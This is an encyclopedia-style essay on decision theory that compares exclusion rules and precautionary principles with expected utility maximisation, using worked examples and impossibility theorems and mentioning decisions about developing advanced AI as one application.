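# Ruling out catastrophic options before maximising expected utility: the theory and its use in decisions about advanced AI

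## What the rule says and how it departs from expected utility

Under an exclusion rule, a decision-maker first rejects every option that could end in catastrophe, or that has too high a chance of doing so, and then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected utility. Such rules come mostly from debates about chemicals, climate and new technologies, where a policy's worst outcome can do far more harm than the policy could do good, and nobody can say with confidence how likely that outcome is. Decisions to train or release highly capable AI systems raise the same problem.

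Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, does not rule out options before comparing them. It weighs a catastrophe by how bad and how probable it is, like any other outcome, so even a very bad catastrophe can count for almost nothing if it is improbable enough. An exclusion rule will therefore sometimes reject the option that expected utility theory recommends, and the rules are controversial because people disagree about whether that is a mistake.

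### Expected utility and its axioms

The standard theory starts from utilities, which are numbers that record how desirable a person finds each possible outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(X) = \sum_i p_i \, u(o_i)$$

A rational person, on this theory, chooses the option with the highest total.

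John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published the best-known version of the theory in 1944, derived utilities from people's preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (revised 2025) illustrates the method with a person who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The odds in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam are adjusted until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Utilities derived this way already include the person's attitude to gambles, which causes a problem for exclusion rules that is discussed later.

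Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences between lotteries fit the expected utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also prefers X to Z. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, in which a person with circular preferences pays a little to complete a round of swaps and ends up with the original option and less money.

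Continuity concerns three outcomes, one bad, one middling and one good. It requires some probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between the middling outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the bad outcome with probability *p* and the good one otherwise. A chance of something even slightly better than the status quo can therefore outweigh a small enough chance of any bad outcome. Many people balk at this when the bad outcome is their own death and the good one is ten dollars. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

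Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, since tails brings Z either way. People often violate independence, most famously in a case the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In one version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 66 percent chance of $2,400, a 33 percent chance of $2,500 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. If a 66 percent chance of $2,400 is replaced with nothing in both options, the choice is between a 34 percent chance of $2,400 and a 33 percent chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500 lottery. This violates independence because both options changed in the same way.

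The theorem implies that any rule that ranks lotteries in a way no expected utility formula can match must break at least one of the four axioms. The theorem covers lotteries with given probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases where the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief, using his sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom.

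### Peterson's rule and the threshold version

The philosopher Martin Peterson stated the step of ruling out acts in 2003. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, his statement excludes any act with a non-zero probability of an outcome whose value is below some constant *c*. It leaves open how to choose among the remaining acts. The zero-tolerance version of the exclusion rule adds the instruction to maximise expected utility among them.

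The constant *c* is the catastrophe line. It matches the definition Peterson had proposed a year earlier, which counts any outcome with utility below a set level as a catastrophe. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, a survey of the field, notes that expected utility theory makes no use of such a line. Outcomes on either side of it affect the choice only through what they add to the total. Stefánsson also shows that the line is less definite than it looks, because its effect depends on what counts as one outcome. The deaths of 155 people in a single train accident may fall below the line. If a higher speed limit causes 155 extra deaths in separate crashes over four months, they fall below it only if the decision-maker treats them as a single outcome of the policy.

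Zero tolerance is severe. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, observes that without some allowance for small risks, any increase in the chance of catastrophe, however tiny, could outweigh any benefit. The threshold version builds in such an allowance. It removes an option X only if

$$P(u < c \mid X) > t$$

where *t* is a stated limit on the probability of catastrophe. Setting *t* to zero gives back Peterson's rule. Whoever uses the threshold version has two numbers to defend instead of one, and neither comes from expected utility theory.

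### An example with three options

Put the catastrophe line at −500 and consider these options.

| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected utility | Worst outcome | Chance of an outcome below −500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for certain | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 100 with probability 0.99, −1,000 with probability 0.01 | 89 | −1,000 | 0.01 |
| C | 40 or 0, with equal chances | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Option B has the highest expected utility, at 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. The zero-tolerance rule excludes B and selects C, which has the higher expected utility of the two remaining options but 69 units less than B. A threshold rule also selects C if its limit is 0.5 percent, but selects B if its limit is 2 percent.

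Maximin picks A. This is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) writes it as

$$\max_{c \in C} \; \min_{s \in S} \; w(c, s)$$

where *C* is the set of available actions, *S* the set of possible states of the world, and *w* the welfare that an action yields in a state. (The small *c* in this formula stands for an action, not for Peterson's constant.) Option A guarantees 10, while C might yield 0.

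The choice between A and C shows how exclusion differs from maximin, which people often confuse with it. An exclusion rule permits a result of 0, which is disappointing but far above −500, whereas maximin gives up half the available expected utility to avoid it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example, in which one option yields 7 or 6 depending on the scenario and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option even if the scenario with payoffs of 7 and 15 has a probability of 0.99. In that case, an exclusion rule with any threshold below 5 selects the second. Defenders of maximin accept that it should be restricted to special conditions, which belong with the discussion of the argument from ignorance.

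The example also shows how narrow the disagreement with expected utility can be. If B's bad outcome were worse than −7,900, still with a probability of 1 percent, B's expected utility would fall below C's 20, and maximising expected utility would also rule out B. The same would happen if the bad outcome stayed at −1,000 but its probability rose above about 7.3 percent. The two approaches disagree only when a catastrophe is bad enough to cross the line but, once multiplied by its probability, too small to cancel the gains. The exclusion rule is abrupt at the line. If B's bad outcome were −499, B would stay on the list and win easily, but at −501 the rule would exclude it, although its expected utility would be only 0.02 lower.

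The exclusion rule respects dominance, a minimal requirement on which decision theorists agree, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The requirement is that nobody should choose an action when another does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Suppose X dominates Y. In any state where X ends below the catastrophe line, Y does too, so X never has the higher probability of catastrophe. The rule therefore cannot exclude X and keep Y. If it keeps both, X has at least as high an expected utility.

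### Which axioms fail

The zero-tolerance version violates continuity. For the outcomes −1,000, 20 and 100, continuity requires some probability *p* at which 20 for certain is exactly as good as a lottery that gives −1,000 with probability *p* and 100 otherwise. For someone who maximises expected utility, *p* is 80/1,100, the 7.3 percent of the previous example. Under zero tolerance no such *p* exists. The lottery is preferred at *p* = 0, where it gives 100 for certain, but the rule excludes it at any higher *p*, even one in a billion, so 20 is preferred. Some philosophers, including Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches, think this violation most clearly separates a precautionary decision rule from expected utility.

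It also raises a question about where the −1,000 came from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method fixes an outcome's utility by finding a lottery that the person accepts as an even exchange. A person who refuses every lottery that includes a catastrophe never accepts such an exchange, so the method assigns the catastrophe no finite utility. A defender of zero tolerance can still write −1,000 in the table, but must base it on some other measure of how bad the outcome is, such as the number of deaths, because it can't represent the person's choices between gambles.

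Peterson also leaves open how to rank two options that the rule removes. Lexical theories that give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe rank them by their probability of catastrophe and use expected utility only to break ties. This violates only continuity, whereas ranking the removed options by expected utility alone would also violate independence.

The threshold version violates independence however one completes it. If the limit is half a percent, the rule removes B, which has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and prefers C. Now suppose the choice is between two tickets. The first gives the safe option A with probability 0.75 and B otherwise, and the second gives A with probability 0.75 and C otherwise. The first ticket carries a 0.25 percent chance of catastrophe, which is under the limit, so the rule allows it. Its expected utility is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 89 = 29.75, against 12.5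 for the second. The rule therefore prefers the ticket containing B, although the only change was to mix B and C with A in the same proportion.

This reversal can make a person abandon their own plan. Imagine that the draw comes first, and that the person chooses between B and C only if the draw does not produce A. In advance, the person plans to choose B. If the moment of choice arrives, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent and the rule now forbids B, though the person has learned nothing new about B itself. A defender could reply that the limit should apply to whole plans and not to the steps within them. But people would then have to keep track of risks they had already run and survived, and anyone who wanted a dangerous option approved would have a reason to package it with harmless ones.

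The threshold version satisfies continuity only in the loose sense that a chance of catastrophe below the limit can be outweighed. It fails the exact condition, which requires a point of indifference. Suppose the limit is half a percent. The lottery between −1,000 and 100 is worth 94.5 when the chance of −1,000 is exactly at the limit, so it ranks well above the option worth 20. The rule excludes the lottery at any higher chance. The ranking therefore switches at the limit without passing through indifference, just as it switches at zero under zero tolerance.

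### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

All of this assumed known probabilities, a situation decision theorists call risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines uncertainty as knowing the possible outcomes but having no probabilities for them, or only partial or imprecise ones, and ignorance as not knowing all the possible outcomes. "Deep uncertainty" is a looser term for severe cases of both.

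A threshold rule requires at least an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Zero tolerance requires only knowing which options could end in catastrophe, which may make it easier to apply when probabilities are uncertain. Maximising expected utility among the remaining options still requires probabilities, unless only one option remains.

Sometimes no option passes the rule. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a dying lake that iron acetate might save. On one scientific opinion the chemical saves the lake, on another the lake recovers anyway, and on a third it dies regardless. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the chemical's harm to land animals as −5. Under the three opinions, in that order, adding the chemical yields −5, −5 or −17, and doing nothing yields −12, 0 or −12. With the catastrophe line at −15, a zero-tolerance rule excludes adding the chemical and leaves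 doing nothing. With the line at −10, the death of the lake is itself a catastrophe, and the rule excludes both options. Peterson's wording contains no instruction for that case.

Ignorance is a harder problem still, because no one can check an outcome they haven't thought of against the line. A strict reader of Peterson's rule might conclude that almost every option could lead to some unimagined catastrophe, in which case the rule would exclude almost everything. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) addresses this by adding a "residual" state that stands for whatever the decision-maker has failed to list. The safe option is preferred if its assumed minimum advantage in the residual state, multiplied by that state's weight, exceeds the risky option's weighted advantage across the listed states. This gives a definite condition for choosing the safe option,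 but it depends on the decision-maker's assumption about how bad the unlisted possibilities could be.

Where AI belongs on this scale is disputable. Stefánsson says it is arguably a catastrophic risk that people know about but for which they have neither numerical probabilities nor reliable comparisons of likelihood. Experts do estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, but Stefánsson regards these estimates as guesses and doubts that it is prudent to base decisions on them.

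### Precautionary principles and two kinds of meta-rule

Exclusion rules belong to a larger, more loosely defined family called precautionary principles. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one excuse for inaction but, unlike an exclusion rule, does not remove any option from consideration. Stefánsson remarks that hardly any reasonable decision rule would require full certainty anyway.

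Philosophers have turned the Rio wording into several more precise principles. Hansson reads precaution as maximin. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from what one could have achieved. In the lake case, maximin advises leaving the water alone, while minimax regret advises adding the chemical. Others treat precaution as a rule about belief. Peterson joined them after proving that certain precautionary decision rules conflict with other principles of choice. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* recounts Peterson's proposal to keep the principle as guidance on what decision-makers should believe when scientific certainty is missing.

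Other readings of the rule are called "meta-rules", a name that covers two different things. One is a rule that rewrites the decision problem before anybody chooses, as Peterson's exclusion rule does. Peterson and Hansson (2005), in *Order-Independent Transformative Decision Rules*, define a transformative decision rule as one that alters the representation of a problem, by changing the acts or states under consideration or by modifying the probabilities or values. Peterson's doctoral thesis, *Transformative Decision Rules: Foundations and Applications* (2003), shows that maximising expected utility itself breaks down into a sequence of such rules.

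The order of the steps can matter. Suppose a regulator also ignores any possibility with a probability below one in a million, and faces an option with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. The option survives if the regulator drops the remote possibility before applying Peterson's rule, but is ruled out if Peterson's rule comes first. In *The precautionary principle*, Katie Steele (2006) also places precaution before the choice, but she treats it as guidance for setting up the problem well, by comparing feasible alternatives and representing every potential outcome, including the scientifically uncertain ones. Standard decision rules can then be used to choose.

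The other kind of meta-rule governs which decision rules are admissible. The main example is the Meta-Precautionary Principle (unrelated to Steele's proposal), which Daniel Steel defends in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). Under this principle, uncertainty about a serious environmental threat does not justify doing nothing. The principle bars decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse, such as one that permits no regulation until someone has quantified the harm. It does not determine whether the limit for arsenic in drinking water should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. A decision-maker could accept Steel's principle and reject Peterson's rule, or the reverse.

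But Steel does require exclusion rules to be consistent, so a rule must not recommend against the same precaution that it supports. One of the book's sample precautionary rules, which is close to zero tolerance, bans any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm. If the ban might also lead to irreversible harm, the rule forbids both the activity and the ban. Steel argues that a minimum standard of evidence does not solve this problem, because the precaution's harms may meet that standard too. The threshold version has the same problem whenever acting and refraining both carry a chance of catastrophe above the limit.

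## Proofs that precautionary rules conflict with other principles of choice

An exclusion rule violates continuity or independence. These are axioms of expected utility theory, which defenders of precaution often reject for catastrophic risks, so a conflict with principles they accept would be a stronger objection. Since 2006, several philosophers have tried to prove that precaution conflicts with such principles. Their theorems require no numerical probabilities, only comparisons, such as that one outcome is worse or more likely than another. But the theorems concern precautionary principles in general, and some do not apply to a rule that removes options from a list and then maximises expected utility.

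### Peterson's two theorems

Three years after stating his exclusion rule, Peterson argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that no precautionary principle is a reasonable decision rule when an outcome may be fatal. He proved two impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking of options can satisfy both a precautionary principle and certain conditions on rational choice.

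Write $f(X)$ for the likelihood that option X ends in catastrophe, $X \succ Y$ for a preference for X over Y, and $X \sim Y$ for indifference. The first theorem concerns a principle Peterson called PP(α), which ranks options by this likelihood alone:

$$f(X) < f(Y) \Rightarrow X \succ Y, \qquad f(X) = f(Y) \Rightarrow X \sim Y$$

Peterson combined it with three conditions. The most important is covariance, the condition that, other things being equal, an option improves as a bad outcome becomes less likely. Suppose X is more likely to yield a bad outcome than a better one. If the two outcomes are swapped, so that each occurs in the states where the other did, the new option X′ must be preferred to X ($X' \succ X$).

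Stewart (2025) later proved in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that PP(α) and covariance are enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose that X and Y each have a 90 percent chance of being harmless. X has a 7 percent chance of killing a thousand people and a 3 percent chance of killing a million, while Y has a 3 percent chance of killing a thousand and a 7 percent chance of killing a million. Both have a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so PP(α) requires indifference between them. But swapping Y's two catastrophes produces X, so covariance requires a preference for X.

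The conflict comes from the second half of PP(α), which treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Exclusion rules don't include this half. If 10 percent is within the limit, the threshold version keeps both options and expected utility favours X. If 10 percent is over the limit, it excludes both. A lexical theory that breaks ties by expected utility also favours X. The first theorem is therefore a problem for almost no one who defends an exclusion rule.

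The second theorem uses a much more cautious principle, PP(δ), which Peterson thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject. The table lists the theorem's four premises. Peterson left "negligibly" and "sufficiently" vague, and here the numbers *n* and *δ* replace them.

| Premise | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| PP(δ) | Prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, if the catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is sufficiently large | $f(X) > n$ and $f(Y) - f(X) \ge \delta$ imply $X \succ Y$ |
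| Archimedes | If a worse ordinary outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of catastrophe makes up for it exactly | If X′ is X with likelihood moved from *a* to a worse outcome *b*, some X″ that differs from X′ in having $f(X'') < f(X')$ satisfies $X'' \sim X$ |
| Dominance | Never prefer Y to X if X does at least as well in every state | $X(s) \succeq Y(s)$ for all *s* implies not $Y \succ X$ |
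| Total order | The ranking covers every pair of options and is transitive | $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$; and $X \succeq Y \succeq Z$ implies $X \succeq Z$ |

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) illustrates the Archimedean condition with an option that yields 10, 5, −5 or −10, each with probability 0.25. Moving 0.1 of probability from 10 to 5 makes the option worse, and then moving 0.1 from −10 to −5 restores its original value exactly.

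Peterson proved that the four premises are inconsistent and concluded that we should reject PP(δ), since the other three seemed fundamental to rational choice. But the inconsistency depends mainly on the Archimedean condition, which requires people to trade catastrophic risk against ordinary benefits. Anyone who already rejects the continuity axiom should be suspicious of this condition, because the two are similar.

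The theorem does not show that exclusion rules are incoherent. PP(δ) applies to pairs of options that both carry a non-negligible chance of catastrophe. The zero-tolerance rule excludes both options and, as Peterson stated it, does not rank them. The threshold rule violates PP(δ) whenever both options fall under the risk limit and the riskier one has the higher expected utility. Lexical theories also avoid the contradiction, because they satisfy PP(δ) but not the Archimedean condition.

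### Boyer-Kassem's objections and Peterson's replies

Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but objects to three of its assumptions. One is that the decision-maker has a complete list of the possible states and of each option's outcome in each state. Nobody can compare the likelihoods of outcomes missing from the list. Yet some writers, including Andy Stirling and David Gee, think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. Their examples include the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer and the link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in humans.

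In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) replied that the theorem assumes only that someone could rank the likelihoods and values, perhaps after learning more, and nothing about what the decision-maker knows. In a rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepted this for likelihoods but not for values, because learning more may not make two very different goods comparable. Peterson's reply protects the theorem, but it doesn't show that precaution goes wrong in the cases Stirling and Gee had in mind, where nobody has the ranking when the decision is due. This doesn't much help defenders of exclusion rules, because those rules have the same trouble with incomplete lists.

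Boyer-Kassem's second objection is to the Archimedean condition, which implies that ordinary benefits can compensate for catastrophic risk. Peterson had described the intuition behind precaution as being that some outcomes are so bad that people ought to avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. Anyone who believes this has no reason to accept the condition, and Peterson conceded that it is at odds with precaution. Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis, and that the choice between them depends on how people value different outcomes, not on whether they are rational. This seems right about Peterson's theorem, though it helps only those who reject such trade-offs altogether.

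The third objection is that PP(δ), as Peterson formally states it, depends only on the most likely catastrophe for each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. Suppose, for illustration, that the first repair kills the team in five scenarios, each with a probability of about 5 percent, and the second kills them in one other scenario, with a probability of 12 percent. If a difference of 5 percentage points is enough for the principle to apply, PP(δ) favours the first repair because 5 percent is lower than 12, even though the first repair's total chance of killing the team is about 25 percent. If the five scenarios are counted as one, PP(δ) favours the second.

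Peterson replies that the merged description is better and that some traditional decision rules also depend on how one divides the states. Stefánsson agrees about the merging, and suggests applying PP(δ) only where each option has a single possible catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem points out that the five scenarios might involve different devices exploding, which would make it unclear which ones to merge. None of this affects exclusion rules as the previous section defined them, because they use the total probability of falling below the catastrophe line, which is 25 percent for the first repair however finely one divides the scenarios.

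### Ignoring small differences in catastrophic risk

Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs, and Steel writes that they often dismiss absolutist readings of the principle as unfair distortions. Steel objected instead that the Archimedean condition requires the compensation to be exact. Suppose a regulator can only sort outcomes into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and evidence into strong, some, minimal and merely possible. The regulator then has no non-arbitrary way to say how much more evidence of an excellent outcome would exactly offset a little more evidence of a catastrophe.

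Stefánsson answers this with a weaker condition. The weak Archimedean condition holds that some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of catastrophe can be *at least* made up for by making a better ordinary outcome more likely relative to a worse one. In symbols, for a given X there is some X′ with

$$f(X') > f(X) \quad \text{and} \quad X' \succeq X$$

A regulator who uses rough categories can accept this without finding a point of exact balance. So can someone who thinks the goods at stake are incommensurable, meaning that no amount of one is exactly as good as any amount of the other. Stefánsson's example is a life measured by pleasure and freedom, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Perhaps no two mixtures are equally good, but a life with 10 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom may be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom.

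Stefánsson cited AI research in 2018 as a case where people accept a higher risk of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits. Most people supported the research for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses, although it plausibly made an existential catastrophe more likely. This is weak evidence that the trade is acceptable, since many of those people may not have believed in the risk.

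Stefánsson's first theorem is that no decision rule satisfies all three of the weak Archimedean condition, PP(δ) and transitivity. The theorem does not assume dominance or a complete ranking. Suppose a 1 percentage point difference in the likelihood of catastrophe is enough for PP(δ) to apply, and consider three policies.

| Policy | Excellent outcome | Ordinary outcome | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
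| X | 20% | 79% | 1.0% |
| Y | 50% | 48.4% | 1.6% |
| Z | 80% | 17.8% | 2.2% |

Moving from X to Y adds 0.6 points of catastrophic risk, too little for PP(δ) to apply, and makes an excellent outcome much more likely. If this makes Y at least as good as X, and Z is at least as good as Y for the same reason, then Z is at least as good as X by transitivity. But Z carries 1.2 points more risk than X, so PP(δ) requires a preference for X over Z. If the person strictly prefers Y to X and Z to Y, each policy is worse than one of the others, and the person is open to the money pump described earlier. An expected utility maximiser who values the three outcomes at 100, 0 and −1,000 avoids this problem, because the expected utilities of X, Y and Z are 10, 34 and 58.

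The proof also needs two assumptions about likelihood. First, it must be possible to raise the likelihood of a catastrophe enough for PP(δ) to apply. Stefánsson considers this assumption innocent, since otherwise the principle would never have any effect. Second, the small increases must eventually add up to an increase of that size. If someone accepted an increase of 0.5 points, then 0.25, then 0.125 and so on, the total would never reach a full point. The requirement that each increase be non-negligible prevents this.

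Given these assumptions, the conflict arises because PP(δ) tolerates small differences. Few people will want to give up transitivity, and a defender who gives up the weak Archimedean condition adopts a much stricter view than PP(δ) was meant to express.

The threshold version of the exclusion rule, which sets a fixed limit, can avoid the cycle. It can rank every permitted option above every removed one and order the options within each group by expected utility, which gives a transitive ranking. An exclusion rule could instead limit how much risk a decision may *add* to the present level. A regulator who forbids any step that adds a full point would allow a move from X to Y and later from Y to Z, but forbid a direct move from X to Z. Stefánsson's theorem applies to this rule unless the regulator always measures from the same starting point, which would make the limit a fixed threshold.

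### Ignoring catastrophic risk below a threshold

Stefánsson's second theorem is aimed at fixed thresholds. Its precautionary principle requires a preference for B over A if their possible catastrophes are equally bad and only A's likelihood of catastrophe exceeds the limit *t*:

$$f(B) \le t < f(A) \;\Rightarrow\; B \succ A$$

This contradicts the weak Archimedean condition for an option exactly at the limit, since no benefit can then make up for any further risk. Stefánsson therefore exempts such options from the condition. This makes the principle compatible with transitivity, but it still conflicts with a requirement called Sub-alternative Dominance.

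The idea behind this requirement is that people often judge a complicated option by its parts. Someone who prefers Boston to Miami in every season should prefer living in Boston all year. More formally, suppose that two options P and Q divide into parts along the same dimensions $E_1, \dots, E_n$, and that all the parts of whichever option is chosen will be carried out. Sub-alternative Dominance then requires that

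$$Q(E_i) \succeq P(E_i) \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; Q \succeq P$$

The requirement has obvious exceptions. A person might prefer a few drinks to none on any given evening, but prefer never drinking to drinking every evening. Stefánsson therefore restricts the requirement to cases without interaction effects, where combining the parts doesn't change how likely or how desirable their outcomes are relative to one another. This restriction excludes the drinking case if remorse becomes more likely with each evening's drinking.

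For example, suppose farmers want to replace two existing chemicals with new ones, and the limit is 0.5 percent. Each of the chemicals could independently cause the same catastrophe. The chance is 0.1 percent for each existing chemical and 0.3 percent for each new one, but the new ones give much better harvests.

| Decision | Risk from first chemical | Risk from second chemical | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
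| Refuse both (P) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.20% |
| Approve both (Q) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.60% |

The total for approving both is $1 - 0.997^2$, or just under 0.6 percent. Each new chemical is within the limit, and its benefits make it preferable to the old one, so Sub-alternative Dominance favours approving both. The threshold principle requires refusing both, because 0.6 percent is over the limit and 0.2 percent is not. Approving only one gives a total of 0.4 percent, which is allowed. A regulator who looked at the total would therefore accept whichever application came first and reject the other, although the two chemicals are equally safe.

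Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies to the threshold version of the exclusion rule without modification. That version never selects an option above the limit when another is below it, and it maximises expected utility among the options below. The proof needs only the trade-offs made in that maximisation. The theorem does not apply to the zero-tolerance version because, without interaction effects, parts that carry no chance of catastrophe combine into a whole that carries none.

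Here, carrying out two individually acceptable policies together pushes the risk over the limit, whereas in the earlier failure of independence a lottery reduced the risk to below the limit.

Stefánsson admits that violating Sub-alternative Dominance may not be incoherent, and puts more weight on the practical problems it causes. A regulator could conclude that the US government is doing enough to prevent environmental catastrophes in each part of the economy but not in the economy as a whole. To be sure of respecting the limit, the regulator would have to consider together all the chemicals for which anyone might ever seek approval. Letting the limit vary from case to case would avoid the contradiction, but Stefánsson doubts that such a rule could give practical guidance without being ad hoc.

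A defender of thresholds can reasonably answer the theoretical objection. Stefánsson's restriction covers interactions that change the relative likelihood or desirability of outcomes, but someone who cares about the total chance of catastrophe thinks each risk matters more when others are already present. A household with a fixed budget can't judge its purchases one at a time either. The comparison is imperfect, because money spent on one thing is unavailable for the next, whereas a limit on risk binds only because somebody chose it. Still, the defender doesn't have to accept that a good rule must always allow decisions to be made one at a time, although the practical problem remains.

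PP(δ) has the same problem, as well as conflicting with transitivity. If a difference of 1 point is enough to trigger the principle and two chemicals each add 0.6 points, PP(δ) does not count against either chemical alone but does count against using both.

### Incomplete rankings of likelihood and value

Many defenders of precaution would say that all these cases are too tidy. In one of Stewart's examples, nobody knows whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or would delay great improvements in millions of lives. Precaution might be coherent in cases like this, where likelihoods and values are hardest to compare. Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend Peterson's theorem to such cases, because the theorem requires a ranking that covers every pair of options.

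Stewart extends it by replacing the ranking with a choice function *C*, which picks out one or more acceptable options from any menu. Two options can both be acceptable without being equally good, because there may be no fact about which is better. Stewart also allows incomplete judgements of likelihood. One event counts as at least as likely as another only if every probability function in a set $\mathcal{P}$ agrees:

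$$E \succeq F \iff P(E) \ge P(F) \text{ for all } P \in \mathcal{P}$$

The set can be as large as one likes. If it contains every possible probability function, almost no comparisons of likelihood remain.

In this setting, PP(δ) makes Y unacceptable in a choice between X and Y if Y is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, Y's catastrophe is no better than X's, and neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely. The Archimedean condition requires at least one pair of options in which Y is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. Stewart proves that the two conditions are inconsistent, because for that pair PP(δ) gives $C(\{X, Y\}) = \{X\}$, while the Archimedean condition puts Y in $C(\{X, Y\})$. The proof uses neither transitivity nor dominance.

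Stewart's proof is short, and one of its premises, the Archimedean condition, simply asserts that PP(δ) has a counterexample. Stewart describes this condition as weaker than Stefánsson's, which is true in that it concerns a single pair and requires only that Y be acceptable. But it also requires the difference in risk to be large enough for PP(δ) to apply, and Stefánsson's condition does not. In the example of the three policies, someone might accept both small steps and still refuse the direct move from X to Z. That person's preferences satisfy Stefánsson's condition but provide no counterexample to PP(δ), so they can be faulted only for violating transitivity.

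The result is more useful as a test of the appeal to incommensurability. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent for X and 3 percent for Y, and another group puts it at 2 percent for X and 5 percent for Y. Suppose also that Y is better on one reasonable way of weighing the benefits and X is better on another. If the two options are therefore incomparable, both should be acceptable. But Y is riskier by both groups' estimates, so PP(δ) rules it out. Incomparability of this kind makes precaution harder to defend, because it removes the basis for ruling out Y, as precaution requires.

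Some writers use "incommensurable" to mean that nothing can outweigh a catastrophe, a use the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jonathan Aldred. That claim would block Stewart's condition, but it means that avoiding catastrophe ranks first, not that some options can't be ranked against each other.

Like Peterson's theorem, this one does not apply to exclusion rules. It also assumes that every menu contains an acceptable option, whereas a zero-tolerance rule may exclude every option. Stewart notes that some decision theorists avoid this problem by stipulating that abstaining or keeping the status quo is always available. For a decision about a dangerous technology, that stipulation helps only if the status quo is free of catastrophic risk.

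Stewart also proposes a rule that applies precaution second. It first keeps every option that maximises expected utility on at least one of the probability functions in $\mathcal{P}$. From these it selects the option whose lowest expected utility, across all the functions, is highest. In the earlier example, option A yields 10 for certain, C has an expected utility of 20, and B yields either 100 or −1,000. If the chance of B's bad outcome is between 1 and 10 percent, B's expected utility lies between 89 and −10. B and C each maximise expected utility on some estimate and A does on none, so the first step removes A. The second step selects C, because its lowest expected utility is 20 and B's is −10. If the range is 1 to 5 percent, B's expected utility is at least 45, so B is the only option left after the first step. An exclusion rule with a limit of half a percent would remove B in both cases.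 Stewart's rule adds caution only when the estimates disagree about which option is best, which may not be enough for someone who thinks a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable even when everyone agrees on the number.

### Precaution outside the scope of the proofs

The theorems concern rules for choosing between options, so they do not affect precaution as guidance about what to believe or how to describe a problem. In *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, Peterson (2007) gives up precaution as a decision rule but keeps it as guidance about belief. His example is TGN1412, an antibody that left six healthy volunteers critically ill in a London drug trial in March 2006. Peterson argues that a precautionary decision rule would have prohibited most clinical trials, including useful ones. Believing the drug was dangerous until science showed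 otherwise would have given the researchers a reason not to dose all six people at almost the same time. The theorems also do not affect Steele's proposal to use precaution in setting up the problem.

Exclusion rules do not have the same immunity, even though Peterson's original rule also acts on the problem before anyone chooses. Steele's guidance leaves the choice to be made by ordinary means from the full list of options, whereas an exclusion rule settles part of the choice by removing options. Together with the instruction to maximise expected utility, the rule selects particular options from a given set, and those selections can be tested against Sub-alternative Dominance. The result in the example of the two chemicals is the same even if the first step is described as "editing the list".

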